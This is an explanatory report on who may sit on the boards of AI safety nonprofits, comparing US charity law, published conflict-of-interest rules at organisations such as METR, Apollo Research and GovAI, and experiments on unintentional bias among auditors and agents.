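# Who may sit on the board of an AI safety nonprofit: rules on employees and large shareholders of frontier AI companies

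## What the board of a safety nonprofit does and how it is tied to AI companies

A safety nonprofit researches, tests or advises on the risks of advanced AI. Much of its work concerns frontier AI companies, the few that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind). For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In 2025 it published a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and a summary of its advice to OpenAI on experiments with a model called gpt-oss.

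The staff who write such reviews answer to a board of directors. Some safety nonprofits have an eligibility rule, which governs who may hold a board seat rather than how sitting members must behave. The strictest rules bar employees of frontier AI companies and people with much of their wealth in those companies' shares. US charity law doesn't bar these people, so a nonprofit that wants such a rule must write its own.

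### What the board decides

Most US charities above a certain size file a public return, Form 990, each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) define the governing body as the group that state law authorises to make governance decisions on the organisation's behalf. For a nonprofit corporation, that group is the board.

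The board's main power is over the chief executive. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *The Attorney General's Guide for Board Members of a Charitable Organization*, the board is responsible for overseeing the chief executive and for seeing that the organisation faithfully carries out its purpose. In California, the board or one of its committees must also approve the chief executive's pay at hiring and whenever the term of employment or the pay changes, according to the California Attorney General. A board that can hire a chief executive can also dismiss one. In the best-known dismissal in the field, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive of the AI company it controlled in November 2023. He was back within a week, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member who had voted to remove him, later left the company, according to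 *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024).

Boards also approve the budget, which for a safety nonprofit can determine how much testing it does and whether it takes a given company's money. They adopt the policies that staff work under and rule on conflicts of interest, which are private interests that could affect, or appear to affect, a person's judgment in their role. Boards can delegate a great deal, and most research decisions never reach them. In California, at least, a board may grant others authority to act but must keep the job of governing. *What every nonprofit board member should know*, a guide by the law firm Adler & Colvin, describes a case in which a board gave a manager complete control of the corporation's property and asked only for periodic reports. The court struck down the arrangement for this reason.

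A nonprofit board usually has nobody above it. Its members typically choose their own successors, and it has no shareholders who could vote them out or sue them, as a company's shareholders can. McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard this as a potentially severe accountability problem. Each appointment also matters more because current members choose future ones.

Several other groups have influence without a vote. Staff do the research and run the organisation, though a chief executive sometimes holds a board seat. Advisers give opinions that the board is free to ignore, and the IRS notes that advisory boards ordinarily have no authority to act for the governing body. Donors can stop giving, which may matter more than any vote, but a gift does not by itself entitle them to a seat. A board observer attends meetings without voting, as Microsoft was entitled to do at OpenAI for a time after Altman's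 return. A rule that covers only voting members would therefore still allow an observer to hear what the directors hear and speak to them.

### The ties to AI companies

Safety nonprofits commonly have four ties to the companies they study: model access, money or free computing, staff who move between them, and personal shareholdings.

A nonprofit can learn little about an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and the developer normally wants confidentiality in return. When a company gives METR access to a non-public model, only the researchers on that evaluation may see its output, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Companies can also give a nonprofit money or let it run their models for free. METR uses a significant amount of this free computing, but it has not accepted funding from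 AI companies and does not take donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

People move in both directions between AI companies and safety nonprofits, because testing a model and building one require many of the same skills. Someone who leaves a company for a nonprofit may still have friends at the company, hold a financial stake in it, or hope to go back.

In a board rule, an employee is someone currently paid to work for a frontier AI company. A shareholder is anyone who owns part of the company, whether or not they ever worked there. Equity is a broader term that includes shares, options and other rights to receive shares. Employees often get equity as part of their pay, and it becomes theirs over time on a vesting schedule. If it vests in equal yearly steps over four years, a person who resigns after two years leaves with half of what the employer promised. A rule that covers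 only employees would therefore apply to a new recruit who may own almost nothing, but not to an engineer who left long ago and still holds very valuable equity.

A person with a conflict has three usual ways of dealing with it. Disclosure means telling the board or the public about the conflict while keeping both the interest and the role. Recusal means staying out of a particular discussion or vote. Divestment means selling or giving away the holding that causes the conflict.

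Suppose a safety nonprofit with a five-member board has tested a frontier AI company's new model. The staff found that the model's safeguards against misuse fail under modest pressure. The company disputes the method, and the nonprofit's chief executive asks the board whether to publish. One board member, Ruth, used to work at the company and still holds vested shares in it worth $1.2 million, out of her total wealth of $3 million. If publication lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose $60,000.

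If Ruth discloses the shares, the other four can discount her arguments, and she still votes. If she recuses herself, the other four vote without the member who knows most about how the company works, and they may tie. If she divests, she can vote with no money at stake, though her old friendships would remain. A strict eligibility rule would have kept her off the board.

### What US law requires

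State law gives Ruth a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The Massachusetts Attorney General's guide defines the duty of care as acting with the care that an ordinarily prudent person would use in her position, and the duty of loyalty as acting in good faith and in a way she reasonably believes to be in the organisation's best interest. California puts both duties in a single section of its code. In the IRS's 2008 guidance, *Governance and Related Topics*, the duty of loyalty also means avoiding conflicts "that are detrimental to the charity". Ruth can meet that standard and keep her shares. She has to vote for what is best for the nonprofit, and the law leaves her and her colleagues to decide whether she can do that.

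The IRS says federal tax law "generally doesn't mandate particular management structures", and a charity may lawfully have no conflict policy. But Form 990 requires a charity to state whether it has a written conflict policy and whether its directors must disclose, at least once a year, interests that could give rise to conflicts, including substantial investment holdings. A charity that monitors and enforces its policy must describe how. Because the form is public, a charity that doesn't want to answer "no" has some reason to adopt a policy, but the form doesn't require it to keep anyone off the board.

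Under that form's definition, a conflict arises when a person in authority can benefit financially from a decision they could make in that role. Ruth meets this definition because keeping the assessment private could protect the value of her shares. An unpaid adviser to the same company probably does not, because the IRS excludes competing duties to two organisations when the person has no material financial interest. The IRS gives the example of someone on the boards of two charities, one of which has publicly opposed legislation that the other will soon consider endorsing. Even a salaried employee might not meet the definition if the board's vote would not affect their salary. The Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* warns grantmakers that personal or political involvements can also divide a director's loyalty.

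Charities can use the sample conflict-of-interest policy that the IRS prints with the instructions for Form 1023, the application for tax-exempt status. A director with a financial interest discloses it and leaves the room while the others decide whether it is a conflict. If it is, the director may make a presentation but must leave before the discussion and vote. The remaining members look for a better deal elsewhere, and if they find none, a majority of the disinterested directors decides whether the arrangement is fair and in the charity's interest.

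That procedure works for contracts but fits Ruth's case poorly. The sample defines a financial interest as a stake in an entity with which the charity has, or is negotiating, a transaction or arrangement. An agreement to test an unreleased model would plausibly count. If the staff had worked only from documents the company had already made public, there might be no arrangement, and Ruth's $1.2 million would fall outside the definition. Even where an agreement exists, the sample regulates only the vote on that agreement. Publishing an assessment is a different kind of decision, because there is no better deal for the board to look for.

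The mismatch arises because the IRS is trying to keep a charity's money from going to insiders. Its *Form 1023* guidance on conflict policies gives the example of a director who votes on a contract between the charity and a business the director owns. In the publication case, the charity loses no money whichever way Ruth votes, but its findings could become less honest, or the public could trust them less.

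The sample includes one eligibility rule, in an insert for hospitals, which bars physicians whom the hospital pays from sitting on any committee that deals with pay. The rule applies only to those committees, and it again addresses money from the charity itself.

#### Who counts as independent

The IRS also asks each charity how many of its voting board members are independent. The word suggests freedom from outside interests, but the IRS gives it a narrower sense. A member is independent if four conditions held throughout the tax year:

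1. Neither the charity nor a related organisation (broadly, one under common control) paid the member as an officer or employee, and no outside party paid the member a reportable sum for services to either of them.
2. The member did not receive more than $10,000 from the charity and its related organisations as an independent contractor, leaving aside reasonable pay for serving on the board.
3. Neither the member nor a relative was involved, directly or through another organisation, in a transaction with the charity that belongs on Schedule L, the part of the return that covers dealings with insiders.
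4. Neither the member nor a relative was involved in a transaction of that type and size with a related organisation.

All four conditions concern dealings with the charity or its affiliates. A board member can donate any amount to the charity and still be independent. In an IRS example about outside employers, a law firm charges a charity $120,000. A board member who owns more than 35% of the firm is not independent, because the payment is large enough to report. A board member who is an associate at the firm, with no ownership stake or senior office, is still independent.

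The same result holds if the law firm is replaced by a frontier AI company. An ordinary engineer at the company could sit on the board of a charity that tests its models and count as independent, provided the company was not paying the engineer for the board work. Ruth would count as independent too, since she holds far less than 35% of the company. The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* guidance requires a charity to use the four-part definition on its return, even if state law defines "independent" differently or the charity's own policy is stricter. A count of "five independent members" on a safety nonprofit's Form 990 therefore does not show who owns AI shares.

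Failing the test has little direct effect, because the member stays on the board and the charity simply reports fewer independent members. The 2008 guidance recommends, but does not require, that boards include independent members and not be dominated by employees and others with family or business ties.

Some states have stricter rules. California's *Corporations Code section 5227* limits "interested persons" to 49% of a charity's board and lets a court remove directors to enforce the limit. Interested persons are people the charity has paid for services in the past 12 months, other than as directors, and their close relatives. A board composed only of frontier AI company employees would comply if the charity paid none of them or their relatives.

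Under the Charity Commission's guidance for England and Wales, *Managing conflicts of interest in a charity*, a trustee (board member) can have a conflict of interest through loyalty to an employer. The trustee must then at least stay out of the discussion and the vote. In serious cases, the charity can decline to appoint a conflicted person.

#### Where a charity's own rule is written down

A US safety nonprofit that wants to keep employees or large shareholders of AI companies off its board can put the rule in its bylaws, which set out how the organisation is governed, or in a separate policy adopted by board resolution. A later change to the rule would be more visible if the rule were in the bylaws, because a charity must report significant bylaw changes on Form 990, and the IRS lists changes to board members' qualifications among them. The charity need not report changes to a separate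 conflict policy there. Federal tax law generally doesn't require a charity to publish either document unless it was part of a public filing, but some charities do. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a public charity founded in 2017, links to its yearly returns and its bylaws, which include its conflict policy, on its *Transparency* page.

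## What the published rules say

The conflict rules that AI safety organisations publish mostly cover who may take part in testing a particular model or making a particular decision, rather than who may sit on the board. Three examples are the governance page of GovAI, an AI governance research group; *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from Apollo Research, which companies pay to test their models; and *We are committed to transparency*, from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also does paid consulting. None of the three bars employees or large shareholders of frontier AI companies from the board or limits how much of a company a person may own. An organisation may have stricter rules in its bylaws or in an internal policy. Apollo Research, for example, describes its published list as "some details" of an internal policy.

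### Who may work on an assessment

The two-sentence conflict statement on METR's About page links to a full policy. METR commits to mitigating conflicts "where possible" in its assessments of companies, and to disclosing in its reports any that remain. If a researcher's sister worked at the company under review, METR could assign the work to someone else. If nobody else had the skills, the researcher would do the work and the report would disclose the relationship.

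Ruth would disclose her conflict to her fellow directors before they voted, whereas METR discloses its conflict to the readers of the report. Those readers can discount the findings, but they learn of the conflict too late to change how METR reached the findings. METR's disclosure also lets outsiders judge whether it handled the conflict well, which they can't do when a director tells only the board.

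METR's short statement doesn't mention directors, relatives, shareholdings or who decides whether mitigation is possible. It is a summary, so the full policy may cover these points.

Apollo Research publishes a more definite rule, which works in three steps:

1. Apollo takes on an evaluation of a particular organisation.
2. It identifies anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in that organisation.
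3. Those people stay out of that evaluation, though they can still work on others.

If Ruth were a researcher at Apollo, she would have to stay out of any evaluation of her former employer because she owns its shares. A colleague with $500 of the same shares would have to stay out too, unless Apollo doesn't count such a small holding as a financial interest. The published rule sets no minimum. It also doesn't specify whether unvested equity, a spouse's salary, or shares held through a fund count, or who at Apollo decides.

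The rule also covers only the company under evaluation. If Apollo evaluated a rival of Ruth's former employer, she could take part, even though a damaging result for the rival might raise the value of her shares. This could easily happen, because there are so few frontier AI companies and they compete so directly.

Two rules from outside the safety nonprofits explicitly cover competitors of the company that creates a conflict. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI news publication Transformer, bars reporters with a significant conflict, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, from covering that company directly. They may still write about its competitors or the wider industry, but the article must disclose the conflict. A stricter rule applies to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who works for the US government and joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.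 According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself in his government job from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company built the model.

It is less clear whether Apollo's rule covers directors. The words "any individual" are broad enough to include a board member, but the rule applies only to taking part in an evaluation, and directors don't normally run evaluations. If a dispute over publication reached Apollo's board, the rule would exclude a director with shares in the evaluated company only if the decision to publish counted as part of the evaluation. That is a reasonable reading, but a director who wanted to stay could dispute it.

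The rest of Apollo's list applies to the whole organisation. For example, Apollo refuses work where the pay depends on the result and work that would misrepresent its research.

### GovAI's graded scheme

GovAI's scheme covers every kind of decision and applies to all team members and affiliates. Its requirements depend on how strong a conflict is judged to be, and conflicts weaker than moderate have no consequence. If a conflict is moderate, GovAI asks the person to recuse themselves from the decision, though they may still tell colleagues what they think. If it is strong, GovAI also asks them to withhold their opinions and "any other inputs that could plausibly bias decisions".

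If Ruth sat on a board with this scheme and her conflict counted as moderate, she could argue against publishing the assessment and then leave the decision to the others. This is close to the IRS sample policy. If her conflict counted as strong, she couldn't argue at all. Whether she could answer a factual question, such as how the company trains its safeguards, is less clear. A true answer can still favour one side, so a cautious chair would probably ask her to stay silent, and the board would have to find the information elsewhere.

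Much therefore depends on the grade, but GovAI doesn't define the grades on its page or say who assigns them. Ruth has 40% of her wealth in the company. One colleague might call that strong because a fall in the share price would hurt her badly, and another moderate because a single report is unlikely to move the price much. GovAI hasn't published a fixed figure that would settle the disagreement. It also words the scheme as a request and gives no penalty for declining.

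The scheme did not keep employees of frontier AI companies out of senior roles. The same page lists Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder and former director, as chair of its advisory board while he was head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged there that such dual roles call for careful attention to conflicts. The position was important because the advisory board was due to become the governing board once GovAI was independent.

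When GovAI wrote that page, it was still a project of Effective Ventures, its fiscal sponsor (a charity that gives a legal home to a project without charitable status of its own). Effective Ventures' trustees had legal authority over GovAI. GovAI had also committed to following its advisory board's nonbinding recommendations. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, made most of the important decisions.

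GovAI is now a US charity in its own right, with a subsidiary in the UK and a board of four:

- Jeffrey Ding, an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at the University of Cambridge
- Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

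McCauley and Toner were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023. GovAI doesn't list any of the four as an employee of a frontier AI company, but this is no evidence of a rule against it, since a board can lack such employees simply because nobody has appointed one.

Fiscal sponsorship also affects where to look for an eligibility rule. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is accountable to the board of its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, according to IAPS's *Governance*. A rule about who may govern IAPS would therefore have to be among Rethink Priorities' rules, and it would apply to a board that also oversees Rethink Priorities' other work.

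### Rules that bind the organisation

FAR.AI's published rules on AI companies cover its dealings as an organisation. Its leadership must approve every consulting engagement, and it caps its revenue from for-profit AI developers. It keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and it won't sign an agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on publicly available models. A leader who owned shares in a client could approve the engagement without breaking any of these rules.

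FAR.AI links to its Form 990 returns for 2022 to 2024 from the same page, but answers to the form's questions about conflict policies and independent directors wouldn't show whether a director owns shares in an AI company.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* explains that gains on these stocks would give Epoch more to spend when its work matters most, because if AI advances quickly, the stocks will probably rise and there will be more to study. The page also commits Epoch to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. An older version of the page described the investments under the heading "Conflict of Interest", next to Epoch's contracts with large AI labs.

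A rule on directors' personal shareholdings wouldn't cover Epoch's own holding of AI stocks. An Epoch director who owns no AI stocks still governs an organisation that gains money when those stocks rise, and the duty of loyalty requires the director to act in that organisation's interests. Epoch doesn't give the size of the holding, so it's hard to tell whether this matters much in practice.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies, so conflicts of interest bear directly on its work. Co-founder Miles Brundage's announcement, *The Launch of AVERI*, names Max Henderson and Mike McCormick as the other board members but doesn't set out conflict rules. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, says that the current company employees among AVERI's donors are not executives. A board rule could also distinguish executives from other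 employees, on the grounds that an executive has more say over what a company does, and usually more equity, than a junior engineer. Neither GovAI nor Apollo makes this distinction in its published rules.

### Rules that bind directors

Apart Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, has a published code of conduct for its board members, last updated in September 2025. A director in a romantic or sexual relationship with an Apart employee, contractor, fellow or regular volunteer must disclose it to the board chair within 48 hours, or to the vice-chair if the chair is the person involved. If the relationship is with another director, the rest of the board must be told within the same period.

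These provisions concern power inside Apart and don't address AI companies, but their procedure is more exact than anything in the public statements of METR, Apollo or GovAI. They specify what a director must disclose, to whom and by when, and who takes over if the usual recipient is compromised. A rule on AI shares would need the same details. A director's household can suddenly become much richer when a spouse's equity vests, and an annual disclosure form might miss this for months.

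A rule also needs some way to detect breaches. FAR.AI tells employees to report suspected violations of law or policy to their supervisor or the chief executive, or to any board member if neither is appropriate, and treats retaliation as grounds for discipline. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Its page *Our Purpose* invites employees, contractors and stakeholders to raise concerns through an outside compliance firm, but contains no conflict rule. An outside channel would be most useful when the person with the conflict is a director, since a junior employee may not want to report one director to another.

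### How a funder and a news publication treat personal interests

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its grants to Epoch AI included one of $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* summarises the rules for its own staff, which cover personal interests in more detail than the safety nonprofits' public statements do.

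Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict, and update it at least once a year. They must disclose family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, among others, if those connections could overlap with their grants. The legal team reviews the list and recommends what to do. It may have the investigator tell the other people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant.

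Whether Coefficient requires recusal or only disclosure depends partly on how intense the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The same friendship could therefore lead to recusal in a large team but only disclosure in a small one. Under GovAI's published scheme, the conflict's grade alone decides the consequence, even if no other reviewer is available. This difference would matter considerably to a five-member board that relies mainly on one conflicted director to understand a technical question.

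Coefficient Giving also generally discourages its staff from sitting on nonprofit boards, especially those of its grantees. A director owes the nonprofit loyalty and confidentiality, and either duty can conflict with a job at the funder. Coefficient allows board service under certain conditions, but it encourages staff to consider being board observers or giving detailed feedback instead. Having staff observe suits the funder because observers don't take on a director's legal duties, but a nonprofit worried about influence would still have the funder's employee at its board meetings.

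The summary from Coefficient, a funder, prohibits *trading* in companies on an internal restricted list and trading on important non-public information. Its definition of personal investments excludes index funds and mutual funds. Transformer, a news publication, prohibits staff from *owning* AI-related funds, owning individual stocks in the companies it covers, or betting on how those stocks will move.

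A ban on trading would let Ruth keep her shares. It could even make them harder to sell, since she might need permission if her former employer were on the restricted list. Under a ban on owning, she would have to sell every share. Transformer's rule amounts to a threshold of zero for individual stocks, so applying it doesn't require knowing the rest of a person's wealth.

| Organisation | Who is covered | Which interests or companies | What the rule does | Bar on board seats or limit on personal shares | Who decides |
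|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (summary statement) | Not specified | Conflicts in its assessments of companies | Mitigates where possible and discloses the rest in reports | Neither in the summary | Not specified in the summary |
| Apollo Research | Any individual | Financial interests in the organisation under evaluation | Recuses the person from that evaluation | Neither published | Not specified |
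| GovAI | Team members and affiliates | Moderate and strong conflicts of any kind | Asks for recusal, and for no opinions if the conflict is strong | Neither on its governance page | Not specified |
| FAR.AI | The organisation | Paid work for AI developers and others | Requires approval and disclosure | Neither on its transparency page | Leadership |
| Epoch AI | The organisation | Research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry | Discloses | Neither on its funding page | Not specified |
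| Apart Research (relationship rules) | Board members | Romantic or sexual relationships with staff or other directors | Requires disclosure within 48 hours | Neither in these rules | Chair, vice-chair or remaining directors receive the disclosure |
| Coefficient Giving (funder) | Staff | Close relationships, outside payments, board seats and investments | Ranges from disclosure to recusal; bans trading in listed companies | Discourages board seats at grantees; no figure for shares | Legal team |
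| Transformer (news publication) | Staff | Companies it covers, and AI-related funds | Bans ownership; keeps conflicted reporters off a company | Individual stocks: zero | Not specified |

Only the funder's and the news publication's rules explicitly mention family members. GovAI's term "strong conflicts" could easily cover a spouse's job, but someone would have to decide that it does. GovAI, Apollo and FAR.AI don't publish a procedure for waiving their rules, so it is unclear whether a director or manager could make an exception for a valued colleague, and whether anyone outside would learn of it.

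### Partnership on AI's divided board

Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings companies, academics and civil society groups together to work on responsible AI. Its early funding came from multi-year grants by Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. The first board had six of each, and Google and DeepMind shared a seat that rotated between them each year.

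A second rule lets directors approve the overall research and strategy but not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. Partnership on AI explains that this keeps directors from dictating results, even when those results hurt the founding companies' profits. Under such a rule, the dispute over Ruth's former employer would never have reached the board, and the staff would have decided whether to publish.

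Directors from companies would still have influence over the work. Even a board that never sees a draft report can decide to leave model testing out of next year's strategy. The Partnership's board also approves every application to join as a partner, and each for-profit partner makes a yearly contribution.

Because the numbers are equal, the company directors can't outvote the others when everyone attends, but by voting together they could block any decision that needs a majority. They may not do so often, since the companies compete with one another and may disagree about what the Partnership should do.

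Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists 17 directors. Seven are listed with a company: Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the bank Capital One. Others are from organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and Brown University, and three are listed with no employer. Seventeen directors can't be split equally between two sides, so either a seat is vacant or at least one director counts toward neither side.

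The list also shows why a rule has to define which companies it covers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies and Capital One isn't, but the bylaws put their directors in the same half of the board. The rule also sorts directors by the type of organisation they represent, so a professor with a large holding of AI shares would count on the not-for-profit side.

### Boards with power over a frontier AI company

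Financial rules also matter for two bodies that have power over a frontier AI company itself. The first is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a group of experts in AI and ethics who gain the power, over time, to elect a majority of the company's board. It traces the idea to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful, while outside laws and norms don't yet constrain AI companies as they do the makers of other powerful technologies.

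The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. The reason is clearest when the company is deciding when to release a model. According to Anthropic's own account, reported by TIME, having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives safety researchers more confidence that a launch would be safe. A trustee with shares would gain personally if the company chose speed. Holding no equity removes that stake, though trustees may still care about Anthropic's success for other reasons.

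A ban on equity is much simpler to apply than a net-worth threshold, because nobody has to value a trustee's house or pension. But a ban on Anthropic equity doesn't by itself cover shares in a rival, or in a listed company such as Amazon that has invested in Anthropic. A rule for trustees also doesn't cover the directors they elect, who govern the company.

The second body is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement after the October 2025 restructuring, which followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation and the company have the same mission. The Foundation also holds ordinary equity in the company, so its stake rises and falls in value with other shareholders' stakes.

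Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The Foundation announced that two executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial services company BNY, also joined both boards. Zico Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Christiano sits on that committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment doesn't mention any limit on directors' personal shareholdings. The recusals it describes apply to his government job, not to his work for the Foundation.

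Even a strict limit on personal holdings would leave the Foundation's own stake in place. Suppose the safety committee wanted to delay a profitable model for six months of further testing. Even if its members owned no shares, the delay could reduce the value of the Foundation's stake and the money available for its charitable work. A director who opposed the delay for that reason would be protecting the charity's assets, which is part of a director's job.

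## The case for barring employees and large shareholders

Several writers on AI testing want those who judge frontier AI companies to have no ties to them, though they draw the line in different places. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 post by the researcher who wrote OpenAI's critique of a popular coding benchmark, proposes that nonprofits test new models before release and that "the companies should not hold any board seats". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess. Neither proposal would bar every employee and large shareholder from a board. The first might still let an engineer join privately, without representing the company, and the second covers auditors, who do the testing that a director only oversees.

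The case for the full bar extends the same reasoning to directors. It has five premises:

1. The director's wealth or job depends on a frontier AI company.
2. The nonprofit's findings can help or harm that company.
3. This dependence can bias a director who is honestly trying to be fair.
4. The conflict affects so many board decisions that the director would constantly have to recuse themselves.
5. Outsiders can't check a director's motives, so they have more reason to trust a plain rule than the board's judgment of each case.

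The first premise is true of anyone the rule is meant to cover. The second is plausible, but the amount of money involved is hard to estimate. Brundage wants insurers, large customers and investors to take outside audits into account. If they did, a bad assessment could raise a company's insurance premiums or lose it a contract. But investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. At that valuation, the 5% fall in the example of Ruth would be $19 billion, which is a lot to attribute to one assessment. If publication lowered the share price by 0.1% instead, Ruth would lose $1,200. Her stake looks more important over a whole term on the board, during which she would help decide how hard the nonprofit presses AI companies in general.

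### How an employee's conflict differs from a shareholder's

Suppose Tom, an engineer at the company who owns none of its shares, sits on the board beside Ruth. He owes loyalty to both his employer and the nonprofit, and their interests may call for opposite votes. He also has to keep each organization's secrets from the other. He may know that the company's next model has the same weakness as the one the staff tested, but be unable to tell the board. He may learn from the board's papers what the nonprofit has found out about rival companies, which his employer would like to know. If his manager hears how he voted, it could affect his next promotion.

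Tom can't fix any of this by selling assets. Most of it would end if he left his job, although he might hope to return. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) includes later jobs at an assessed company among the things that can weaken an assessor's scrutiny without fraud.

Ruth has no manager at the company, so her conflict is mainly about money. It grows and shrinks with the value of her shares, which can change very fast. By May 2026, Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A former employee's 0.001% stake would have grown from $3.8 million to about $9.7 million in three months, ignoring any new shares issued in between.

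Ruth could end the conflict by selling her shares, if the company let her. Koivula and Tlaie point out that employees of AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell. Anthropic was planning a stock market listing, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. A listing would eventually make selling easier, but a critical assessment of the company could then change a director's wealth on the day it came out.

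A rule might cover both employees and large shareholders, because one that covered only employees would let Ruth in and one that covered only large shareholders would let Tom in. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, similarly wants to protect safety teams inside AI companies from both the profit motive and the company hierarchy. He would do this partly by setting aside money for their work, so that they can oppose the chief executive without fearing for their jobs.

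### Experiments on bias without intent

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that bias is often unintentional. Under their theory of "moral seduction", professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, a nonprofit can't prevent bias just by choosing honest directors.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from the Big Four accounting firms read five hypothetical cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half were told that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the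 investor 21%. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, so the result is suggestive but needs repeating. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, though Moore and colleagues did not consider that difference statistically significant.

No real client was involved, and nobody's pay depended on the answers. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". A gap in their answers under those conditions suggests that merely imagining whom you work for can bias a close judgment. Whether to publish a contested assessment is also a close judgment. The result is less relevant when the evidence is clear.

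The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They negotiated the sale of a fictional company, which a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. Each agent first advised their client, then privately gave the experimenters an honest estimate of the company's value. An agent whose private estimate was within $3 million of the professors' figure earned an extra $3.

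The agents still favoured their own side. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. The experiment had no neutral agents for comparison, so some of that shortfall may have been ordinary error, but ordinary error wouldn't explain such a large gap between the two sides.

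Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat $9, some got a share of their client's gains, and some could earn future business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private estimates. Even agents on the flat fee favoured their client, though they gained nothing by doing so. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to one side affected private beliefs more than money did.

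This supports barring Tom more than barring Ruth, since he answers to the company and she only owns part of it. But it doesn't show that her shares are harmless. The experiment divided 56 agents among three pay schemes and two sides, or about nine per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The agents also had only a few dollars at stake, whereas Ruth has 40% of her wealth.

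In the third experiment, another 112 volunteers did the same task, but every agent received a flat fee. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside their client, and some spent a few minutes getting to know their client. Sellers' agents again gave higher private values than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, but how well they knew their clients had no significant effect. The agents were also poor judges of their own accuracy. When offered a bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57% took it, but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

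A director's assurance that her shares won't influence her is therefore weak evidence that they won't. Moore and colleagues give the example of Justice Antonin Scalia, who refused in 2004 to recuse himself from a case involving his friend Dick Cheney, then vice-president. Scalia objected to the idea that a Supreme Court justice could be bought so cheaply. His objection doesn't address unconscious bias, though it may be a good answer to a charge of corruption.

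Moore and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the second and third experiments: the agents may have kept their private estimates in line with what they had already told their clients. On the board, an employee who defends the company at work would face the same pressure to be consistent, but a shareholder who has never spoken for the company would not. Moore and colleagues also suggest that removing partisan allegiances "may be the only way to eliminate conflict of interest". The experiments don't establish this, because they compared people in different roles and didn't test disclosure, recusal or any other remedy.

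### Evidence from drug trials

Drug research offers much more evidence, and it comes from real studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, brought together 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, which also notes that earlier reviews had reached similar results.

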